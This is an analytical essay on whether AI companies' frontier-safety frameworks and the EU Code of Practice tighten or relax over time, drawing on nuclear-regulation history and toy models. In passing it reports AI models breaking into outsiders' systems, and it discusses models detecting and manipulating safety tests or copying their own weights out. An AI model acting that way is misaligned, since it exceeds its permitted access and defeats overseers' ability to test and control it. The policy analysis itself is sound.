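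The narrower wording didn't postpone the declaration for long. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic said in a 2 November filing to the US securities regulator that it might be approaching the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have been expected to have security against state-backed thieves, or to stop until it did. Version 3.4 instead commits it to researching unconventional forms of security, logging all critical AI development work, systematically testing its models' behaviour, making stronger internal attempts to break its filters, and producing Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The company has therefore relaxed what it requires of itself in response to the same evidence.

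Anthropic announced the crossing on the basis of a forecast, although its newest released model hadn't met the threshold and the company could have waited. Karnofsky's defenders can cite this as evidence, since his argument implies that companies will declare more readily once the penalty for declaring falls. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose anything that could matter to investors, and one declaration isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

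### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Most major frameworks make some allowance for competitors' actions. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause, a footnote, widened from emergencies to ordinary competition. The 2023 policy mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that a more advanced AI could help prevent. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation in that case.

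Version 3.0 removed the need for such a clause by turning the stricter safeguards into recommendations. If Anthropic thinks AI developers as a group are imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must now compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

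OpenAI, too, may relax its safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google says the whole field would need to adopt its SL4 recommendation. Meta classes a model as Critical only if it *uniquely* enables a catastrophe, so a rival's release could move a Meta model below that threshold even if the model itself hasn't changed.

A company can sometimes justify removing a filter from its model. If anyone can download an equally capable model without filters, keeping the filter may annoy the company's users and protect nobody. Removing it would then be a response to changed circumstances. But this reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it one after another.

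Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies offer similar models with filters, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. One company removes its filters, and the chance rises to 1 per cent. Each further unfiltered model gives attackers another option and adds 0.2 percentage points. If the other four companies follow a rule that permits any increase below 0.25 points, each of them can remove its filters too. Together they would add 0.8 points, bringing the chance to 1.8 per cent, even though each complied with the rule.

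The process is also hard to reverse. The first company to restore its filters would bear the whole cost of doing so but lower the chance by only 0.2 percentage points. All five would have to restore theirs to get back to 0.1 per cent. Marginal-risk clauses can therefore lead companies to weaken their safeguards step by step, with little incentive for any one of them to restore its own.

Anthropic has added promises that pull the other way. It will delay development if necessary in two situations:

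- it has built, or is about to build, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better at a similar cost, though not necessarily a delay.

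These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Mathur reports that, according to Amodei, leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If even one competitor near the front has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026, but this gives outsiders little idea of when it would.

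### What rose in 2026

In 2026, companies weakened their written promises about the future while strengthening the safeguards they applied to actual models. OpenAI tightened its safety reviews after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and paused some work on Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's models had also broken into outsiders' systems. According to thezvi, the company first played this down in a letter to Congress that attributed the incidents to misconfiguration rather than to the models' goals, and later walked the letter back. If a badly configured test caused a break-in, the remedy is a better test environment, but if the model would have done the same elsewhere, the incident is evidence about the model, and stricter requirements for training and release would be a fitting response.

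Twenty days after declaring that it had met the research threshold, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next generation of models. News reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reports that the company moved pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* gives the same dates and adds that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

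The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from model development to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. It set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It also began checking, before adopting a major new training method, whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause of the delay, but the declaration on 10 November is a plausible cause. If Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress, it has reason to want stronger security before it trains the models that might do so. The argument that the delay is tracking rather than escalation depends on that forecast.

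Anthropic dropped the implied duty to pause in February but voluntarily slowed down in November, which also complicates the view that it was freeing itself from costly promises. The delay may not have cost it much, however. Its shares were up 8 per cent after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece, although share prices can rise for many reasons.

Governments have raised requirements more cautiously. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The leading companies already did this, and a legal duty to publish a framework doesn't determine how strict it must be. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate compliance document. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticised version 3, complains that this document contains no binding provisions on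 models used only inside the company.

In November Amodei proposed a much stronger law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Regulators could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. The law would also limit self-improvement by AI systems and control the pace of development. The law would restore the duty to pause that Anthropic had dropped, but apply it to every company.

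The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it needs others to act with it, and it partly answers Williams and Freund, who said in the spring that the company should push harder for regulation. But a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked earlier in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law, and thezvi doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

### Which changes were escalation?

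The test is whether a developer must now do more for the same model, with the same evidence about its abilities and its attackers.

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three (October 2024) | Relaxation | Same models, fewer tests |
| Ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers ASL-3 (October 2024) | Relaxation | Anthropic changed its mind about how dangerous the ability was |
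| New threshold for help to state weapons programmes (March 2025) | Tracking | Covers a stronger ability and leaves current models alone |
| More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Relaxation | A narrower attacker for the same models |
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Tracking | Better test results, though ambiguous ones |
| Implied pause and SL4-type security dropped (February 2026) | Relaxation | Cost and competition, not lower danger |
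| Risk Reports and Roadmap added (February 2026) | Mild escalation | New duties for existing models without a new finding about them |
| Research threshold narrowed (July 2026) | Relaxation | A steady rate of progress no longer counts |
| OpenAI's new reviews and safety arguments (summer 2026) | Tracking | A serious incident |
| Anthropic's higher standards before training (November 2026) | Tracking, for now | A forecast that someone still has to check |
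| State and European laws on frameworks | Mostly tracking | More capable models, and rules close to existing practice |

A few of these verdicts could reasonably go the other way. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late, which looks bad. But it also found that the shorter interval had made teams rush, and a thorough test twice a year may reveal more than a hasty one every quarter. Anthropic also excluded more insiders in the same month that it first activated ASL-3. It argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the filters than from an employee who stole the weights, because a single bypass method can work for many people. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave no new evidence about employees.

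The requirements have clearly escalated only in reporting, where Anthropic accepted new duties to explain itself in exchange for giving up its promise to stop. Reports take staff time, but they don't raise the cost of training or releasing a model the way extra steel and concrete raised the cost of a reactor.

Apart from the change to the testing interval, the relaxations also all concerned requirements that had not yet taken effect, though some were about to. The nuclear comparison fails here because an AI company writes its own requirements and can remove an expensive one before it has to comply. The NRC could impose a backfit on a company that didn't want it, so requirements accumulated until somebody restrained the regulator.

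### Did speculative threats weaken the standards?

Some critics think worst-case thinking about AI has lowered safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to human existence has helped AI companies replace established safety methods with weaker ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and they focus mainly on military and other safety-critical uses.

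Engineers of such systems traditionally start from a tolerance, the amount of harm society will accept from a particular system in a particular use. They turn this into a threshold and then assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold. One standard scale grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from 1 to 10 per cent of the time at one end to 0.001 to 0.01 per cent at the other.

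Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have skipped the first step. No government has agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, so the companies choose their own, and they test a model's general abilities instead of its reliability at a specific job. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable. Once a company persuades officials that losing a race to China would be the real catastrophe, those officials can come to see an unreliable system as safer than a delay.

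They are right that the frameworks don't state how much risk is tolerable. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but gives no probability, and OpenAI's advisory group decides for itself what "sufficiently" reduces a risk. Their account of the race also fits what happened ten months after they wrote, when Anthropic dropped its most demanding requirements mainly because of what its competitors might do, not because it had found the danger to be smaller.

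The claim about speculative threats fits less well. Nobody had seen a novice build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, yet fear of it raised the requirements, leading companies to add filters and security that no earlier standard had required of a general-purpose chatbot. Speculation can still do harm indirectly, because the worse the imagined catastrophe, the easier it is to argue that a careful company must stay ahead of a careless one. But the race then lowers the standard, and a company that feared only lost sales would have the same reason to keep up.

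Khlaaf and Myers West would need an example of a system that officials approved based on general AI tests but that would have failed the ordinary standard to show that the new methods had weakened an existing threshold. Their closest examples are Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that assessed AI models for military use by their capabilities instead of by traditional safety methods, and Israel's use of AI to help choose targets in Gaza. Both give good reason to worry about poorly tested military systems, but neither shows that fear of human extinction was the cause, since armed forces often want new technology quickly. Some officials also kept to the older standard. The US Navy's chief information officer, for example, advised against using commercial models in operations.

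Khlaaf and Myers West also present the nuclear precedent too favorably when they describe American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. The AEC chose its maximum credible accident without calculating a probability, and it withheld worrying test results from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The NRC didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, when about a hundred reactors were already operating or close to operating.

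The proposal to set explicit tolerances is still a good one, but the engineering scale would need changes to apply to misuse. It measures how often a system fails when it is needed, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter fails on 1 per cent of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. Cutting the failure rate to 0.01 per cent lowers that chance to 1 per cent, but it rises back to 63 per cent if the attacker tries 10,000 times. A tolerance for misuse would therefore have to state how persistent an attacker the filter must withstand, and regulators would first have to choose that attacker, as they did for nuclear sites.

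## Under what conditions do worst-case requirements stop rising?

Whether a worst-case requirement settles depends on how strongly the threat responds to the defence, and on what planners start from at each review. A small model with invented numbers illustrates both. At each review, planners set:

next requirement = expected threat + margin for uncertainty + k × present requirement

Here k measures how strongly the threat responds to the defence. If k is 0.5, every 10 units of protection lead attackers to add 5 units of strength. If attackers don't react, k is 0. The table assumes an expected threat of 10, a margin of 4 and a starting requirement of 10. The last column shows a different procedure, in which planners add 20 per cent to the previous requirement.

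| Reviews so far | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.1 | Add 20% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 19 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 27.4 | 102 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 14 | 28.0 | 249 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 28.0 | 869 | 383 |

When k is below 1, each round of reaction is smaller than the last, as in the stable version of Richardson's arms race model. The requirement settles at (threat + margin) / (1 − k), which is 14 if k is 0 and 28 if k is 0.5. When k is 1.1, each round is larger than the last and the requirement grows without limit.

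In the last column, the threat stays at 10 and nobody reacts to anything. The requirement still grows without limit because planners add each new margin to a figure that already includes the earlier ones. If they added 20 per cent to the expected threat instead, the requirement would stay at 12.

Planners rarely know k, so they may assume the worst about that too. If k is really 0.3, the requirement should settle at 20, but planners who assume 1.1 will keep raising it forever, even though the attackers' behaviour doesn't justify it.

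### Six conditions

Six conditions can keep requirements from growing without limit. The most detailed AI rules to check these conditions against are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

| Condition | How it limits growth | Present in AI rules? |
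|---|---|---|
| Credibility cut-off | Keeps remote scenarios out of the expected threat | Partly |
| Division of responsibility with the state | Limits which attackers a company must stop | Companies draw a line themselves, but the EU Code doesn't |
| Cost-benefit test for additions | Rejects safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent | Only as a general idea of proportionality |
| Fixed safety goal | Says how low the risk must be | No common figure |
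| Evidence that can lower a requirement | Lets planners reduce the threat or the margin | Yes, but requirements can rise more easily than fall |
| Coordination among competitors | Removes some attackers and discourages undercutting | Only as conditional promises |

### A credibility cut-off

Google applies a kind of cut-off by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and setting each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to make one possible. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities, because it wants to plan for teams that real attackers could assemble.

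The EU Code is most precise about thieves. It describes an outside attacker without state backing as roughly ten experienced professionals who already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This closely matches the attacker in RAND's SL3, and a company can design its security around it. But this attacker is a minimum, and the Code sets no maximum, because companies must also protect against "other expected threat actors" and the Code tells them to extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.

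None of these documents gives a probability below which planners can disregard a scenario. Nuclear regulators also worked for years without such a threshold, but its absence means that two careful planners can disagree about which scenarios are foreseeable.

### Who has to stop a state?

American nuclear plants don't have to defend against an enemy state, because the armed forces are responsible for that. Anthropic set a similar limit for itself when it designed its ASL-3 security to stop non-state attackers. But a company's decision not to defend against states doesn't make any government responsible for doing so.

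The EU Code has no such exemption, and a state could count as one of the other expected attackers. The Code also treats AI models as possible insiders, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Government protection against foreign spies wouldn't do much to stop a model from doing this.

A proper division of responsibility would specify which attackers companies must stop and what the government will do about the rest. Without it, a company may face a requirement it can't meet, or may drop the strongest attackers from its plans, leaving nobody to stop them.

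### Is the next safeguard worth its cost?

The backfit rule made nuclear regulators compare the costs and benefits of many upgrades. The AI documents contain weaker versions of this idea. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The EU Code's principle of proportionality ties the amount of scrutiny to the size of the risk, but doesn't compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit.

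Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is a different question from whether a particular safeguard is worth adding. Suppose a model's benefits are valued at 100 and its risks at 20, and a filter would cost 5 and reduce the risk by 1. The model is worth releasing with or without the filter, but the filter isn't worth adding. If the filter reduced the risk by 15, it would be well worth adding, yet the model would still pass without it. A company therefore needs to test separately whether each safeguard is worth adding.

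The Code also has a rule that can raise requirements. Companies must use frameworks and tests that are at least "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research and beyond accepted best practice. When one company develops a better test, the others may have to adopt it even if their models are no more dangerous than before, which resembles adding 20 per cent to the last requirement.

This has two limits. A company may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, and the Code encourages cheaper methods that work equally well. Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards is closer to a cost test, because it covers only safeguards that cost about the same or less.

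### A fixed safety goal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative safety goal, under which a developer would have to show that its system had less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that killed at least 1,000 people. This limit is a hundred times stricter than Laurence's target for Canadian reactors.

A goal for each system doesn't limit the total risk. If 15 companies each ran four systems exactly at this limit, and the risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 6 in a million per year. To keep the total constant as the number of systems grew, regulators would have to tighten the goal for each one.

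Showing that a system met the goal would also be very hard. From experience alone, being 95 per cent confident that it did would take about 30 million system-years without a disaster. AI developers have few measured failure rates of the kind that Laurence multiplied together, and the Frontier Model Forum says that even developers' numerical estimates often come from experts rather than historical data.

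The EU Code lets each company write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies can express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", and they must include an "appropriate" safety margin. They can revise the criteria if they record how and why. Anthropic notes that laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. But defining how much harm counts as catastrophic doesn't set a limit on how likely that harm is allowed to be.

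### Evidence that lowers a requirement

Some AI safeguard requirements can fall. Under the EU Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Google can lower its recommended security level for similar reasons. If a model sets off an early warning but turns out to be far from the dangerous capability, Google can also move the warning threshold.

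In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring its basic security standard to protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It explained that models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

The margin for uncertainty can shrink too. The EU Code tells companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been when choosing the margin, so a company with a record of accurate assessments could justify a smaller one. In the model with k at 0.5, cutting the margin from 4 to 2 would lower the final requirement from 28 to 24.

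Bad news can lead to changes sooner than good news. Google and signatories of the Code review their frameworks about once a year, or earlier if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate, but reassuring evidence doesn't trigger an early review. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons "equally or more robust" over time, which is close to a written rule against ever weakening them. That promise is easy to defend while models and attackers are improving, but it would be harder to defend if a large trial showed that some of the protections were unnecessary.

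### Coordination among competitors

An agreement can lower requirements by reducing the number of attackers that safeguards must stop. For models that greatly accelerate research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies and states inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. In the model with k at 0.5, if this reduced the expected threat from 10 to 6, the final requirement would fall from 28 to 20. The reduction depends on being able to check that members keep the rules, as the arms control treaties did.

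Coordination may be easier than people assume. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that a race to build superintelligent AI need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

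To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose your government values survival at 100 if it leads the world, 70 if the countries share power and 40 if the rival leads, and values extinction at zero. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win.

| Your choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Rush | 50 | 33 |

Each country's best choice is to match its rival, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the countries could end up in either. Strong safeguards might work the same way among companies, with each keeping them if it expected the others to. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what its rival does.

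Verification is the main obstacle to coordination. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that inspectors could monitor software the way they monitor uranium. Baker argues in one of them that the problem could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on computer chips. For now, coordination consists mostly of conditional promises like Anthropic's.

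### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that it isn't useful because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, people disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that a comparison can still help people describe a problem precisely, avoid old mistakes and consider more ambitious policies. Learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful too. Hatz's argument supports using nuclear history to find the conditions that matter, but gives little reason to copy particular rules or numbers. Most of the studies also concern weapons, treaties and international institutions, while research that applies lessons from reactor safety to domestic AI regulation is newer.

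The first important difference is that AI capabilities keep rising. If the expected threat in the model grows by 5 at every review and k is 0.5, the requirement eventually rises by 10 each time and never settles, although it is tracking a real threat. The schedule of how much protection a given capability needs can still settle. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for rising capabilities by limiting how long each safety argument lasts. An argument covers a year of expected improvements in how people use the AI model, plus some further training, and then the developer has to write a new one.

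Tests also become less reliable over time. A reactor pump can't detect an inspection, but Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect tests and manipulate the results. At the highest capability level, AI systems might also have produced much of the evidence about their own safety. Planners then need a larger margin even if the threat is the same. Raising the margin from 4 to 8, with k at 0.5, would raise the final requirement from 28 to 36, though better tests could lower it again.

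Better models can help defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic plans to use AI to search the records of its development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Google counts on automated defence against cyberattacks but is less hopeful about some biological and similar weapons, because defences against them are hard to build. The same rise in capability may therefore justify a larger increase in safeguards for biology than for hacking.

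Finally, AI developers write many of their own rules, and Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Regulators need expert staff to judge whether a company's rules are good enough. When the Code was published, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said that the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office should grow to 100 people. They also complained that nobody at the office was responsible for following the latest developments in AI and working out how these affected its work.

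### Is k above or below 1?

Neither the company frameworks nor the EU Code estimates k, so any answer has to rely mainly on reasoning about how attackers behave.

Misuse filters probably have a k below 1, because a filter doesn't threaten anyone the way a new missile does and so gives people no new reason to want a weapon. Attackers do adapt, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers", but many users will give up when a filter blocks them, or switch to another model. Switching lowers the pressure on the company with the strong filter, though it may not make the public any safer.

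Records of attacks could make k look higher than it is. Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a weak filter, and ten of them are experts. The company improves the filter, and the other 990 give up. The average attacker is now far more skilled, but nobody has become more dangerous. A planner who looked only at the skill of the remaining attackers might conclude that improving the filter had made the threat worse.

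The theft of model weights is harder to judge. Suppose a model's weights are worth $50 million to a criminal group. If better security raises the cost of stealing them from $5 million to $20 million, the group may spend more, and k will look high. If the cost rises to $60 million, the group should give up. A state may be willing to pay much more, but even the strongest state has a limited budget and other targets. This suggests that k eventually falls below 1, although it could exceed 1 while attackers are still willing to match each improvement. More capable models are also worth more to a thief, but that raises the expected threat rather than k.

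Stronger security could also alarm a rival government if it looked like preparation for a permanent lead in AI. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This is a theoretical result about racing and doesn't measure how thieves respond to security.

Soviet spies obtained atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, argues that key AI ideas would leak even under similar protection. The Manhattan Project case shows that a determined state can defeat strong security, but it doesn't show that the security made the Soviet Union try harder, which is what a high k would mean.

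Companies could start to measure k with data they already collect. They could compare the number, skill and spending of attackers before and after a safeguard upgrade, adjusting for any improvement in the model. If an upgrade added 10 units of protection and the threat then rose by 3, k would be about 0.3. The EU Code suggests that companies gather information about breaches of their usage rules and watch public forums and known malware. If they shared the results, the AI Office could compare several companies and see whether attackers had moved from one to another.

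### Settling too low

The strongest objection to these conditions is that a stable requirement may be far too weak. If the true threat is 10 but planners believe it is 5, the requirement settles at 9 in the model where attackers don't react. Fukushima's tsunami design basis of 6.1 metres was also stable before a much larger wave hit the plant.

A cut-off, a division of responsibility and a cost-benefit test mostly hold requirements down, while a safety goal and a rule for responding to evidence can raise or lower them. A company that adopted only the first three could have a very stable framework that didn't cover the company's worst danger. This risk is serious for AI because the companies that pay for the safeguards also help choose them. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial aviation, and that a neutral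 outsider should have to certify it. He says this is "vastly more" than companies currently have to do.

One reply is that continually raising requirements doesn't correct a mistaken view of the threat. Planners who expect novices to misuse a model may keep adding filters without making its weights any harder to steal. They also need a way to discover that they have planned for the wrong attacker.

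The EU Code requires a company to tell the AI Office, before releasing a model, why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. If one of those conditions occurs, officials can ask why the requirement hasn't changed, but only if the company thought of the condition and described it clearly enough for them to recognise it.

Safety cases go further by treating a system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think they give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, although there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. Their value for AI would depend heavily on whether reviewers could reject a weak one.

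Planners can also prepare for having set the requirement too low by keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw a model when a new danger appears. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, so it needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.
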